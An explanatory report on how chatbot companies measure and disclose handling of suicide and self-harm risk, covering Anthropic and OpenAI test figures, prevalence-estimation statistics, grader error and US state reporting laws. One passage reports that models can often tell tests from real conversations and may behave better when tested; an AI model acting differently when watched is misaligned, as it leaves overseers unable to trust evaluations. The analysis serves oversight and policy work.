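Anthropic published its own figures in December 2025. They are all test results, and the post contains no estimate of how many Claude users are at risk. Anthropic used three kinds of test:

- **Single-turn tests** consist of one invented message without any prior conversation. Some messages show clear risk, some are harmless (a question about suicide prevention research, for example), and some are ambiguous.
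- **Multi-turn tests** are longer exchanges. They check, among other things, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.
- **Prefilled conversations** are real ones that users shared through Claude's feedback button. Claude has to continue them from the middle and treats the earlier answers as its own, although older models wrote them and sometimes handled the situation badly.

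| | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, clear risk: appropriate answers | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Single-turn, harmless requests: refusals | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-turn: appropriate answers | 86% | 78% | not given | 56% |
| Prefilled: appropriate answers | 91% | 73% | not given | 36% |

The single-turn test hardly distinguishes the two models. Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on it, and its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6%. In the multi-turn scenarios, however, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately only 56% of the time, compared with 86% for Opus 4.5. Single-turn results alone would not have shown how much worse the older model was in longer conversations, where some signs of risk first appear. The multi-turn scores may be lower partly because the standard is stricter, since a single answer can't show whether Claude becomes overbearing.

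The refusal rates are useful because they show that Anthropic's models did not score highly by refusing all discussion of suicide. A rate of 0.075% also suggests that the test covered more than 1,300 answers to harmless requests, since one refusal among fewer answers would give a higher rate. Anthropic did not give the number of cases in the other tests or explain in detail what counts as appropriate.

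These results don't measure how often Claude fails its users. Anthropic ran the tests without the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on Claude.ai, which include guidance on sensitive topics. The results also leave out the crisis banner. Claude.ai users may therefore be better protected than the scores suggest. Anthropic added that the prefilled test measures only whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely Claude is to respond well from the start.

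Anthropic could probably estimate how often at-risk conversations occur in actual use. For a study of a different problem, it examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder. The researchers looked for what they called disempowerment, which covers ways that relying on an AI model can undermine people's judgment. The same approach would produce a figure to compare with OpenAI's, though it would not establish who is truly at risk.

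Every six months, Anthropic reports on government requests for user data and on child sexual abuse material, and the same page links to its protocol for suicide and self-harm risk. According to the protocol, Anthropic also has procedures for concerns that reach it from outside its automated detection, such as reports from users. The reporting page would be an obvious place to publish a count of confirmed cases that the classifier missed and these procedures caught. That count would help outsiders set an upper limit on the classifier's recall.

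### Which figures can be compared

The two posts have very little in common:

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users at risk | 0.15% a week | not given |
| Failing responses in production traffic | 65% fewer, no rate | not given |
| One message with clear risk | not given | 98.6–99.3% |
| Hard or multi-turn conversations | 91% | 78–86% |
| Long or prefilled conversations | over 95% | 73–91% |
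| Refusals of harmless requests | not given | 0–0.075% |
| Rating by clinicians | 52% fewer undesirable answers | not given |

Only two rows have a score from both companies. ChatGPT scores higher in each, but this does not show that it is safer, because each company chose its own conversations, set their difficulty and graded the answers by its own standard. OpenAI's score would fall if it added harder conversations, even if ChatGPT stayed the same.

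Rates of improvement aren't comparable across companies either. Failures in Anthropic's multi-turn test fell by 68% between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, from 44% to 14%, while OpenAI's fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. A company whose earlier model did badly has more room to improve, and a company can choose which earlier model to use as the baseline. The only sound comparisons are between models from one company on the same test. These can help customers decide whether to use that company's newer model, but they can't help anyone choose between ChatGPT and Claude.

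Other large AI companies, including Google, Meta, xAI (which makes Grok), DeepSeek and Character.AI, do not appear to have published a comparable estimate of how many of their chatbot users are at risk. Meta's figures on suicide and self-injury cover posts on Facebook and Instagram, not its chatbot.

Companies have a reason not to publish such figures. OpenAI's disclosure led to headlines about a million people in crisis, while companies that published nothing avoided such coverage, even though their users may be at equal or greater risk. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies develop their approaches largely in isolation, and that legal sensitivity and competition limit what they share. They list evaluation and reporting among the issues on which the industry has no common position. In March 2026, the Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices to work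 on these questions. The group included staff from leading AI companies and mental health organizations, as well as people with experience of suicide and self-harm.

Researchers rely on what users choose to share. Mills Rodrigo reported that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization, had collected almost 450 accounts of people who lost touch with reality after using chatbots. Two studies used nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Such collections can show how conversations go wrong but not how often, because people submit chats that went badly. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Mills Rodrigo that he wanted more data from the large AI companies to help policymakers make better-informed decisions.

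### OpenAI's report on teenagers

Lawmakers and parents want figures about teenagers most. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, which has stronger protections and sends alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that its system cards would include new tests of how models respond to under-18s in difficult cases involving self-harm and other sensitive topics. The company also promised to publish its findings.

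Its first report on teen use followed on October 7, 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, gave three main figures:

- Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.
- Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break.
- In nearly half of the conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

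The average gives little information about the heaviest users. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT on a given day, they would account for 3.6 minutes of a 15-minute average, or about a quarter. If the 2% is a daily figure and different teenagers have long sessions on different days, the share who have at least one in a month could be many times higher.

OpenAI presented the figure on break reminders as a sign that its measures work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. Suppose that 40% of such conversations would end or pause within five minutes without a reminder. If the share with a reminder is 48%, the reminder made a difference in only 8% of conversations. OpenAI could measure the effect by delaying the reminder a few minutes for a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. The result would still only measure screen time, and closing the chat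 does not obviously help a teenager in crisis unless they go on to talk to someone else.

None of the figures in the Reuters story concerned self-harm or alerts to parents. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), described the alerts but gave no count of them. It reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The same teenager can also use it for emotional support, so this figure doesn't show that few do.

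Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had listed in August what parents still did not know: how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, how often the system fails to send one when it should, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. The share of linked accounts is especially important because alerts can't reach parents who haven't linked one. If 10% of teenagers had linked accounts and were as likely to be at risk as other teenagers, a system that caught 80% of serious cases among them would alert parents to 8% of all serious cases. On the day OpenAI published its report, Common Sense Media released tests in which alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI disputes these findings.

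### The people who read flagged chats

The published figures also leave out much of what happens after the software flags a conversation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

A small team could not review every case, because spending three minutes on each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate would take 60,000 hours a week, the work of 1,500 full-time staff. OpenAI has never suggested that people should read every such conversation, and many users would object. Software therefore has to select the few cases a person sees, and its mistakes at that stage can matter as much as the chatbot's answers.

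The 65% reduction and the 91% test score would be the same whether the review team had a backlog of a day or a month. To show whether human review works, OpenAI would have to publish how many conversations its software sends to reviewers, the share they read, and how long people wait. The waiting time would have to include unread cases, because otherwise a team that read a hundred new cases within minutes and never opened thousands of others would appear extremely fast.

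## Why rare conversations are hard to count

When a condition is rare, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI made this point in a footnote to its October 2025 figures, using a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so only about 1% of the people flagged would have the disease. Suicide risk is also rare in chatbot traffic, so the share of users a classifier flags can differ greatly from the share who are at risk.

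### Correcting the flagged share

A company that knows its classifier's recall and specificity can correct for the errors:

**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the fact that every flag is either correct or a false alarm.

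Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people. If its specificity is 99.9%, it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the users who are not at risk, or about 1,000 people. That leaves about 500 correct flags. If the classifier catches 80% of the people at risk (its recall), then about 625 users, or 0.063%, are at risk.

The table repeats the calculation for three levels of specificity, with recall fixed at 80%. These rates are hypothetical because OpenAI has published neither its recall nor its specificity.

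| Specificity | True prevalence | Precision | At-risk people among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 33% | 0.5 million |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 67% | 1.0 million |
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 93% | 1.4 million |

A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in specificity nearly triples the estimate. Recall affects it much less. At a specificity of 99.95%, lowering recall from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.125% to 0.167%.

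If a company flags 0.15% of its users, the formula gives a negative prevalence for any specificity below 99.85%, because false alarms alone would exceed the total number flagged. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result means the error rates don't fit the flagged share. Outsiders can therefore rule out a specificity below 99.85% for that company.

Specificity is also hard to measure precisely. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which had been measured in only 32 women without HIV. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, a chatbot company would have to check about 190,000 conversations without risk.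 Those conversations would also have to resemble its real traffic, because a classifier that rarely flags recipes may often wrongly flag song lyrics.

### Finding enough cases

A random sample of chatbot traffic contains very few at-risk messages. If 0.05% of messages are at-risk, a sample needs about 800,000 messages to include 400 true cases. The margin of error is then about 10% of the estimate, so estimates would usually fall between 0.045% and 0.055%. At one minute per message, labelling the sample would take more than 13,000 hours. Estimates for smaller groups would be less precise. If teenagers sent 5% of the messages, the sample would contain only about 20 of their cases, and the margin of error for them would be more than 40% of the estimate.

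A company needs fewer labels if it samples more heavily from messages that its classifier scores as risky and then weights the results to correct for this, as platforms do when they sample views. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that this method raised the share of violating items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it made the margin of error 46% smaller. A sample that ignored the scores would have needed more than three times as many labels for the same precision.

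The weak point is the at-risk messages with low scores. Suppose a million messages include 500 at-risk ones, and 400 of those are among the 10,000 messages with the highest scores. The company labels 5,000 of the high-scoring messages and 5,000 of the other 990,000. In the first group it finds about 200 cases, which correctly implies 400. In the second group, each labelled message stands for 198 messages, so the estimate depends heavily on luck:

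| Low-scoring cases found | Estimated prevalence (true value 0.05%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.08% |

The method is right on average, but about 60% of such samples would contain no low-scoring case and so would miss a fifth of the true total. A company that never labels low-scoring messages would estimate 0.04% every time, however many high-scoring ones it read. It would also miss people who only hint at suicide, because a classifier is most likely to give their messages low scores.

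Pinterest's system avoids this bias by giving every item some chance of selection. But favoring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In the most extreme version of the simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, yet the margin of error was 2.9 times as large as in a moderate version because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

Pinterest's language model labels more than a million items a day for about 95% less than human review costs. But if 0.1% of items are harmful and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its positive labels are wrong. Labelling more items reduces the margin of error but not this bias. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply a correction formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

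Weighting a sample cannot recover conversations that had no chance of being selected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, but excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone who wants to keep suicidal thoughts private might well choose a temporary chat, so a prevalence estimate with the same exclusions could be too low.

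### Users, conversations or messages

The same week of traffic can produce very different figures. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten conversations and send ten messages in each. Two of the users are at risk. One sends a single at-risk message, and the other returns on five nights and sends eight at-risk messages each time.

| Unit | At-risk | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
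| Conversations | 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Messages | 41 | 100,000 | 0.041% |

If everyone also used the chatbot for coding and sent twice as many messages, the message figure would halve, even though the same two people would be in the same danger. The user figure would stay at 0.2%, but it would also stay at 0.2% if the second person came back every night instead of five times.

The unit also affects the classifier's error rates. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages, a specificity of 99.99%. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. Specificity per user is therefore only about 99%, and about 10,000 of a million such users would be wrongly flagged each week. Real errors probably cluster, since one novelist may trigger many of them, so fewer users would be affected. Counting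 by user raises recall, however. A classifier that catches half of all at-risk messages has a 50% chance of flagging the first person in the example and would almost certainly flag the second.

A company that publishes a share of users needs to report error rates per user, because error rates per message would make its estimate look far more reliable than it is.

### When the labels are uncertain

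The correction formula treats human labels as correct. This is reasonable if trained readers usually agree about who is at risk. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations (97%, a kappa of roughly 0.9).

Experts agree much less about whether a chatbot's answer was good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 answers to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. A reliability of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Disagreement was among the highest for answers about suicide and self-harm.

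Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists applying different principles. On the scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a difference like this doesn't. A company could raise its score just by replacing the stricter psychiatrist. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is, but their disagreement is consistent with the 71–77% agreement that OpenAI reported among its clinicians.

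Automated graders add their own errors. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the validation study of VERA-MH, compared 1,350 pairs of ratings from an AI judge and a clinician. In 4.5% of the pairs, only the clinician saw a high potential for harm, and in 3.9%, only the judge did. These figures imply that the judge missed about a fifth of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. The errors nearly cancel out in the test because harmful ratings were common, at roughly 22%, but they would not in real traffic. If 1% of real answers were harmful, a judge with those error rates would report nearly 6%.

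Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction formula for AI graders, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the grader's error rates. But those rates can differ depending on which chatbot is being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that applying one set of error rates to two models can reverse which one appears better. In a test on biology questions, the corrected figures favored the wrong model with high confidence.

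An invented example shows how this could happen with failing responses. The old chatbot fails 4% of the time and the new one 3%. The grader catches 80% of the failures in both, but it wrongly marks as failures 1% of the old chatbot's good answers and 3% of the new one's, perhaps because the new chatbot's style is unfamiliar.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4.0% | 3.0% |
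| Rate reported by the grader | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Corrected with the old chatbot's error rates | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The new chatbot is better but looks worse, and the correction widens the gap. To avoid this error, a company has to check its grader against human labels separately for each model, and comparisons between companies require the same check.

### The audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues faced many of these problems when they audited Ash. They drew two random batches of 10,000 conversations and had a language model, the "judge", screen each conversation four times for possible cases.

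| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the judge had to flag a conversation | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as at-risk | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources shown | 3 | 0 |

The researchers searched less thoroughly in December, so the drop from three failures to none does not show that Ash improved. Under the stricter rule, the clinicians never saw conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice, which are likely to include the most ambiguous cases. One of the September failures, for example, depended on a two-letter abbreviation in the user's last message.

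The paper reports the three failures as 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. They are also 3.75% of the 80 at-risk conversations that the classifier missed. The most informative denominator would be all at-risk conversations, but clinicians didn't review the 456 that both systems flagged. If the 1% prevalence in the random sample of 600 held for all 20,000, about 200 were at risk and the failure rate was about 1.5%.

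Even that could be too low, because the clinicians could not find failures in conversations that the judge had also missed. The random sample avoids this problem but is small. It contained no failures, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5% of all conversations. That would be 100 failures in 20,000, or half of the estimated 200 at-risk conversations.

The paper's authors also had an interest in a good result. Slingshot AI employed four of them and helped fund the research of a fifth, Matteo Malgaroli of New York University. The paper calls the three failures "edge cases" rather than true misses, although its own clinicians had classified them as conversations with risk and no crisis resources. Still, it includes enough detail for readers to calculate the less flattering rates, which the large AI companies have not provided.

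### Hard tests and real traffic

The same study ran Ash's model through several published tests, and the results varied widely. On one set of clearly unsafe requests, 0.05% of its answers were unsafe. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from another test, 0.4% of its answers were harmful, and the share rose to 10% when the tester added an innocent-sounding reason for asking.

Stamatis and colleagues concluded that failure rates in tests were far higher than in real use. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tests and the audit differed in three ways:

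- **Conversations:** Every test prompt concerned a dangerous subject, while most of the 20,000 real conversations involved no risk at all.
- **Failures:** The tests looked for harmful content. The audit checked only whether crisis resources appeared, so an answer that included both would have passed.
- **System:** The tests used the model alone, while real users also had the classifier and the banner.

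The tests show what the model can be led to do, while the audit shows how often the whole product left out crisis resources, so a company can't calculate either result from the other.

Hard tests can also poorly predict whether a new model will do better in real use. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's tests, built from prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, with what happened after release. Among the types of prohibited content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Another method, in which the new model writes the next answer in a random sample of past conversations, got the direction right 92% of the time. The study covered misbehavior in general rather than self-harm specifically.

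One reason may be that models can often detect a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests and mislabeled about 5% of the real conversations. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a user.

The new method has limits too. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, largely because many rates barely changed. Its worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. It also usually misses the rarest failures, because something that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Companies still need deliberately hard tests to find those failures.

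## What laws and regulators ask chatbot companies to report, 2025 to 2027

From 2027, California, Oregon and Washington will require companies to publish how often their chatbots displayed a hotline number. Companies need only a log to count this, whereas estimating how many users are at risk requires large samples, trained readers and corrections for error. Even companies that have never published such an estimate will have to publish the hotline count if the laws cover their chatbots.

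### Three laws with almost the same figure

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From July 1, 2027, companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports on its website. Each report has three parts:

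- the number of crisis referral notices the company issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts among users
- its protocols for preventing chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require companies to publish a referral count and a description of their protocols.

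| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a referral | Suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders |
| Place of publication | State office's website | A public website | Company's website and app |
| Timing | Yearly from July 1, 2027 | By December 31 each year | No yearly deadline |
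| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people | Lawsuits by injured people | Attorney general and private lawsuits |

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions, such as Replika. Washington's definition is similar. Oregon's covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* warns that even this narrower definition could cover products not marketed as companions. Still, a company could plausibly decide that it must report on its general-purpose chatbot in California but not in Oregon.

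None of the three laws defines what counts as one referral. If a chatbot repeats a hotline number in ten successive answers, one company may count ten referrals and another may count one. The laws are also unclear about whether companies should count only users in the state. About 12% of Americans live in California, so a national count could be about eight times as high as a California count.

The reporting dates are also confusing. Oregon's first reports are due by the end of 2027 and must cover the previous calendar year, 2026, when the law was not yet in force. Referrals made in January 2027 may not appear until December 2028. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* says it is unclear whether Washington's count should include referrals from before the law took effect. If so, the first figures could appear in January 2027, half a year before California's reports begin.

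### Who can act on a false report

The three laws give people much stronger grounds to sue over a missing referral than over a wrong count. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. But the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025), an analysis of a draft with the same rule, explains that a purely procedural violation would not support a lawsuit. A user whose condition got worse after a chatbot failed to refer them might have a case, but a wrong number in an annual report seems unlikely to injure anyone in this sense.

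SB 243 also does not give the Office of Suicide Prevention the power to check the reports or fine a company for a false one. The law leaves other legal remedies in place, so California might be able to treat a false report as a deceptive statement, as the states did with Meta's enforcement reports. Oregon likewise relies on lawsuits by people who have suffered a loss or injury. Washington's law is stronger here because it makes any violation an unfair or deceptive practice that the state's attorney general can pursue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

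The first version of Oregon's bill would have required companies to send their reports to the Oregon Health Authority, which would have published a summary. An amendment instead required companies to post the reports on public websites, according to the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary*. Readers who want to compare companies will therefore have to find each report themselves, and no state agency is responsible for checking for missing reports.

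### Other states and Congress

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but a company can do both without publishing any figures.

Colorado's law requires companies to report annually to the attorney general on their protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, starting January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The summary mentions no referral count, so the reports seem to contain only descriptions, which can't show how often a system does what it is supposed to do. The attorney general's office will make the reported data public, according to BillTrack50 (2026), which tracks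 legislation.

Colorado's attorney general is also writing rules to clarify parts of the law. The August 2026 draft lists factors for judging whether a company has done enough to protect minors from sexual content and emotional dependence. One factor is how well the company tests and monitors its safeguards. The draft rules could be a model for rules on suicide protocols, and Tobey and colleagues expect that other states' regulators and courts may look to them.

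Referral counts would be hard to compare across these states even if every state required companies to report them. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island also require referrals for threats of harm to others or imminent violence, and that Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. A company that kept a separate count for each state could therefore report different totals for identical conversations.

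Congress is considering several bills on chatbots, including the SAFE Bots Act, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act. In mid-2026, MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled.

### How SB 243 changed

The first draft of SB 243, from January 2025, apparently required companies to report suicidal thoughts detected among minors, including attempts and deaths, according to Citizen Portal's *California mandates regulations for chatbot usage among minors to prevent risks*. A chatbot company would rarely learn of either outcome. By March the bill covered users of all ages and required two counts:

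| Version | Figures in the annual report | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Times the company detected suicidal thoughts; times the chatbot brought up suicide | By a third party |
| July 2025 | The same two counts | By an independent third party, with a public summary |
| September 2025 (enacted) | Crisis referrals issued | None |

The March version of the bill required companies to send their reports to the Department of Health Care Services. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) pointed out that the bill gave the department no instructions for using them, and suggested choosing another recipient. By July, lawmakers had changed the recipient to the Office of Suicide Prevention.

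Lawmakers made the largest changes on September 4, less than a week before the Assembly approved the bill 59 to 1. They replaced the two counts with the number of referrals, removed the audits, delayed the first reports until July 2027, and exempted some video games and smart speakers. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly vote, described the new arrangement as self-reporting.

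### Who wanted the changes, and why

A coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet argued that annual reports and audits would be expensive for general-purpose chatbots and would do little to reduce risk. In reply, *Companion chatbots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts, and assumed that the companies already tracked how often those systems flagged something. It accepted that audits might add costs but argued that they would keep companies from "grading their own homework".

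The reply is convincing for the count of detected cases, because a company with a classifier can easily log its flags. It is less convincing for the count of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned suicide first, because a company would need a separate system to find them all.

In July the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary also warned that the two counts might violate the First Amendment, because companies would have to identify and quantify particular kinds of speech by their users. It cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the decision against California's reporting law for social media. The committee thought SB 243 was easier to defend than that law, because it concerned suicide risk rather than political opinions and did not require companies to adopt any policy on speech. Even so, the bill's author, state senator Steve Padilla, was interested in narrowing the reporting section.

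It isn't clear who proposed counting referrals instead, but this concern probably played a part. A referral is the company's own action, so the company can count it without classifying what users said. The industry's objections to cost are a more likely reason that lawmakers removed the audits, since the constitutional argument does not explain that change.

A rival bill, AB 1064, gave the industry another reason to negotiate. It would have banned companion chatbots for children unless companies could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reported that several industry groups came to support SB 243 as an alternative after winning significant concessions. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had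 opposed SB 243, now said the bill would make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products". TechNet still had concerns, and a coalition of AI startups asked Newsom to veto both bills.

Two people familiar with the talks told Lima-Strong that lawmakers had consulted the governor's office on the recent amendments, and Padilla confirmed that he had worked closely with the office.

Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California and the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support. The pediatricians warned that the weaker bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected, and that without the audits and other lost protections it risked becoming "an empty gesture". In *SB 243*, a letter to Padilla on behalf of Tech Oversight California, Haworth (2025) objected to four changes, including the loss of audits and the delay in reporting.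 Haworth did not list the switch from reporting detected cases to reporting referrals, although it removed the only figures about what users and chatbots had said.

Padilla defended the compromise by telling Lima-Strong that he would want the strongest possible protections, but that there would be none unless the legislature passed the bill and the governor signed it.

### What the earlier drafts would have shown

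The original counts also had problems. The number of detected cases would have depended on the classifier, so a company could have reported fewer cases by detecting fewer. The number of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have mixed dangerous behavior, such as suggesting suicide to a user, with good practice. A chatbot that responds to a hint of despair by asking directly about suicidal thoughts may be doing what a clinician would do, but a company could have lowered this number by training its chatbot not to ask.

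The audits might have been more valuable, depending on what the auditors examined. The July version required auditors to check whether a company complied with the law. They might have confirmed that the company had a protocol and counted its flags correctly without looking for at-risk conversations that its system had missed.

The enacted law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the annual report may include only the three listed items, which do not include the results of that measurement. A company that had estimated its recall would have to publish the estimate elsewhere, unless the office accepted it as part of the description of a protocol.

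### Two companies with the same count

Suppose companies A and B each report 100,000 referrals, and no conversation has more than one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Referrals in at-risk conversations | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Referrals in other conversations | 0 | 50,000 |
| **Referrals reported** | **100,000** | **100,000** |
| Share of at-risk conversations with a referral | 80% | 5% |
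| At-risk conversations without a referral | 25,000 | 950,000 |

Company A and Company B would have identical entries on the state's website. Company A refers four out of five people who need a referral, and nobody else. Company B refers only one in 20 of the people who need a referral, and half of its referrals go to people who are not at risk.

The reports required by earlier drafts of SB 243 would not have shown the difference. If both companies refer everyone their systems flag, each would also have reported 100,000 detected cases. Company B's figures would still have left out the 950,000 at-risk conversations it missed.

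Changes from year to year are just as ambiguous. If company B reports 50,000 referrals the next year, it may have eliminated false alarms and still be referring 50,000 people at risk, or it may now be referring only 25,000 people at risk and 25,000 who are not.

The published protocols could help somewhat. If company B disclosed that it refers only people who describe a plan, readers could guess that it misses many others. But the laws do not require companies to publish their classifiers' thresholds or error rates, and a company could describe its protocol in general terms.

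The laws also give companies a reason to show too many referrals, because they can be sued for leaving one out but lose almost nothing by showing an unnecessary one.

### The case for counting referrals

The count still has advantages. Software can record each notice as it appears, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether the user was at risk, a question on which clinicians may disagree. Once a law or regulator defines a referral, an auditor could also check the total against the company's logs.

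Reporting the number of referrals is also cheap. California's Department of Public Health expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff, and the cost to companies should be small if they already log these notices. A small company can count its referrals even if it can't afford to have clinicians read thousands of conversations.

Reporting the total also poses little risk to privacy. Companies can produce it without anyone reading a conversation, and California and Oregon both prohibit personal information in the reports. Estimating recall, by contrast, requires examining conversations from many people who never mentioned suicide.

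Counting referrals is probably also the safest choice legally, but it still carries some constitutional risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the requirement to have a suicide protocol in an earlier version of the law was itself a vague regulation of speech. If a court struck down the corresponding requirement in the enacted law, there would be little left to count, because the count covers only referrals made under that requirement.

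The count can also help identify extreme failures. If a chatbot with tens of millions of users issued only 40 referrals in a year, something would almost certainly be wrong with its detection, referrals or records. A sudden fall to zero would be equally alarming.

The referral count can also serve as a rough check on a company's other figures. If ChatGPT gave one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, the total would be about 62 million a year worldwide. The state laws also cover people who express suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the true total should be higher. If OpenAI reported a worldwide total of five million, then its estimate was too high, many people at risk received no referral, or the company counted referrals in an unusual way. Journalists and regulators could then ask the company which explanation was right, since the report alone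 would not show this.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, to provide information on their safety practices. The FTC wanted to know how they measure, test and monitor possible negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Nieubuurt (2026) in *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*, an analysis for Oregon's legislature.

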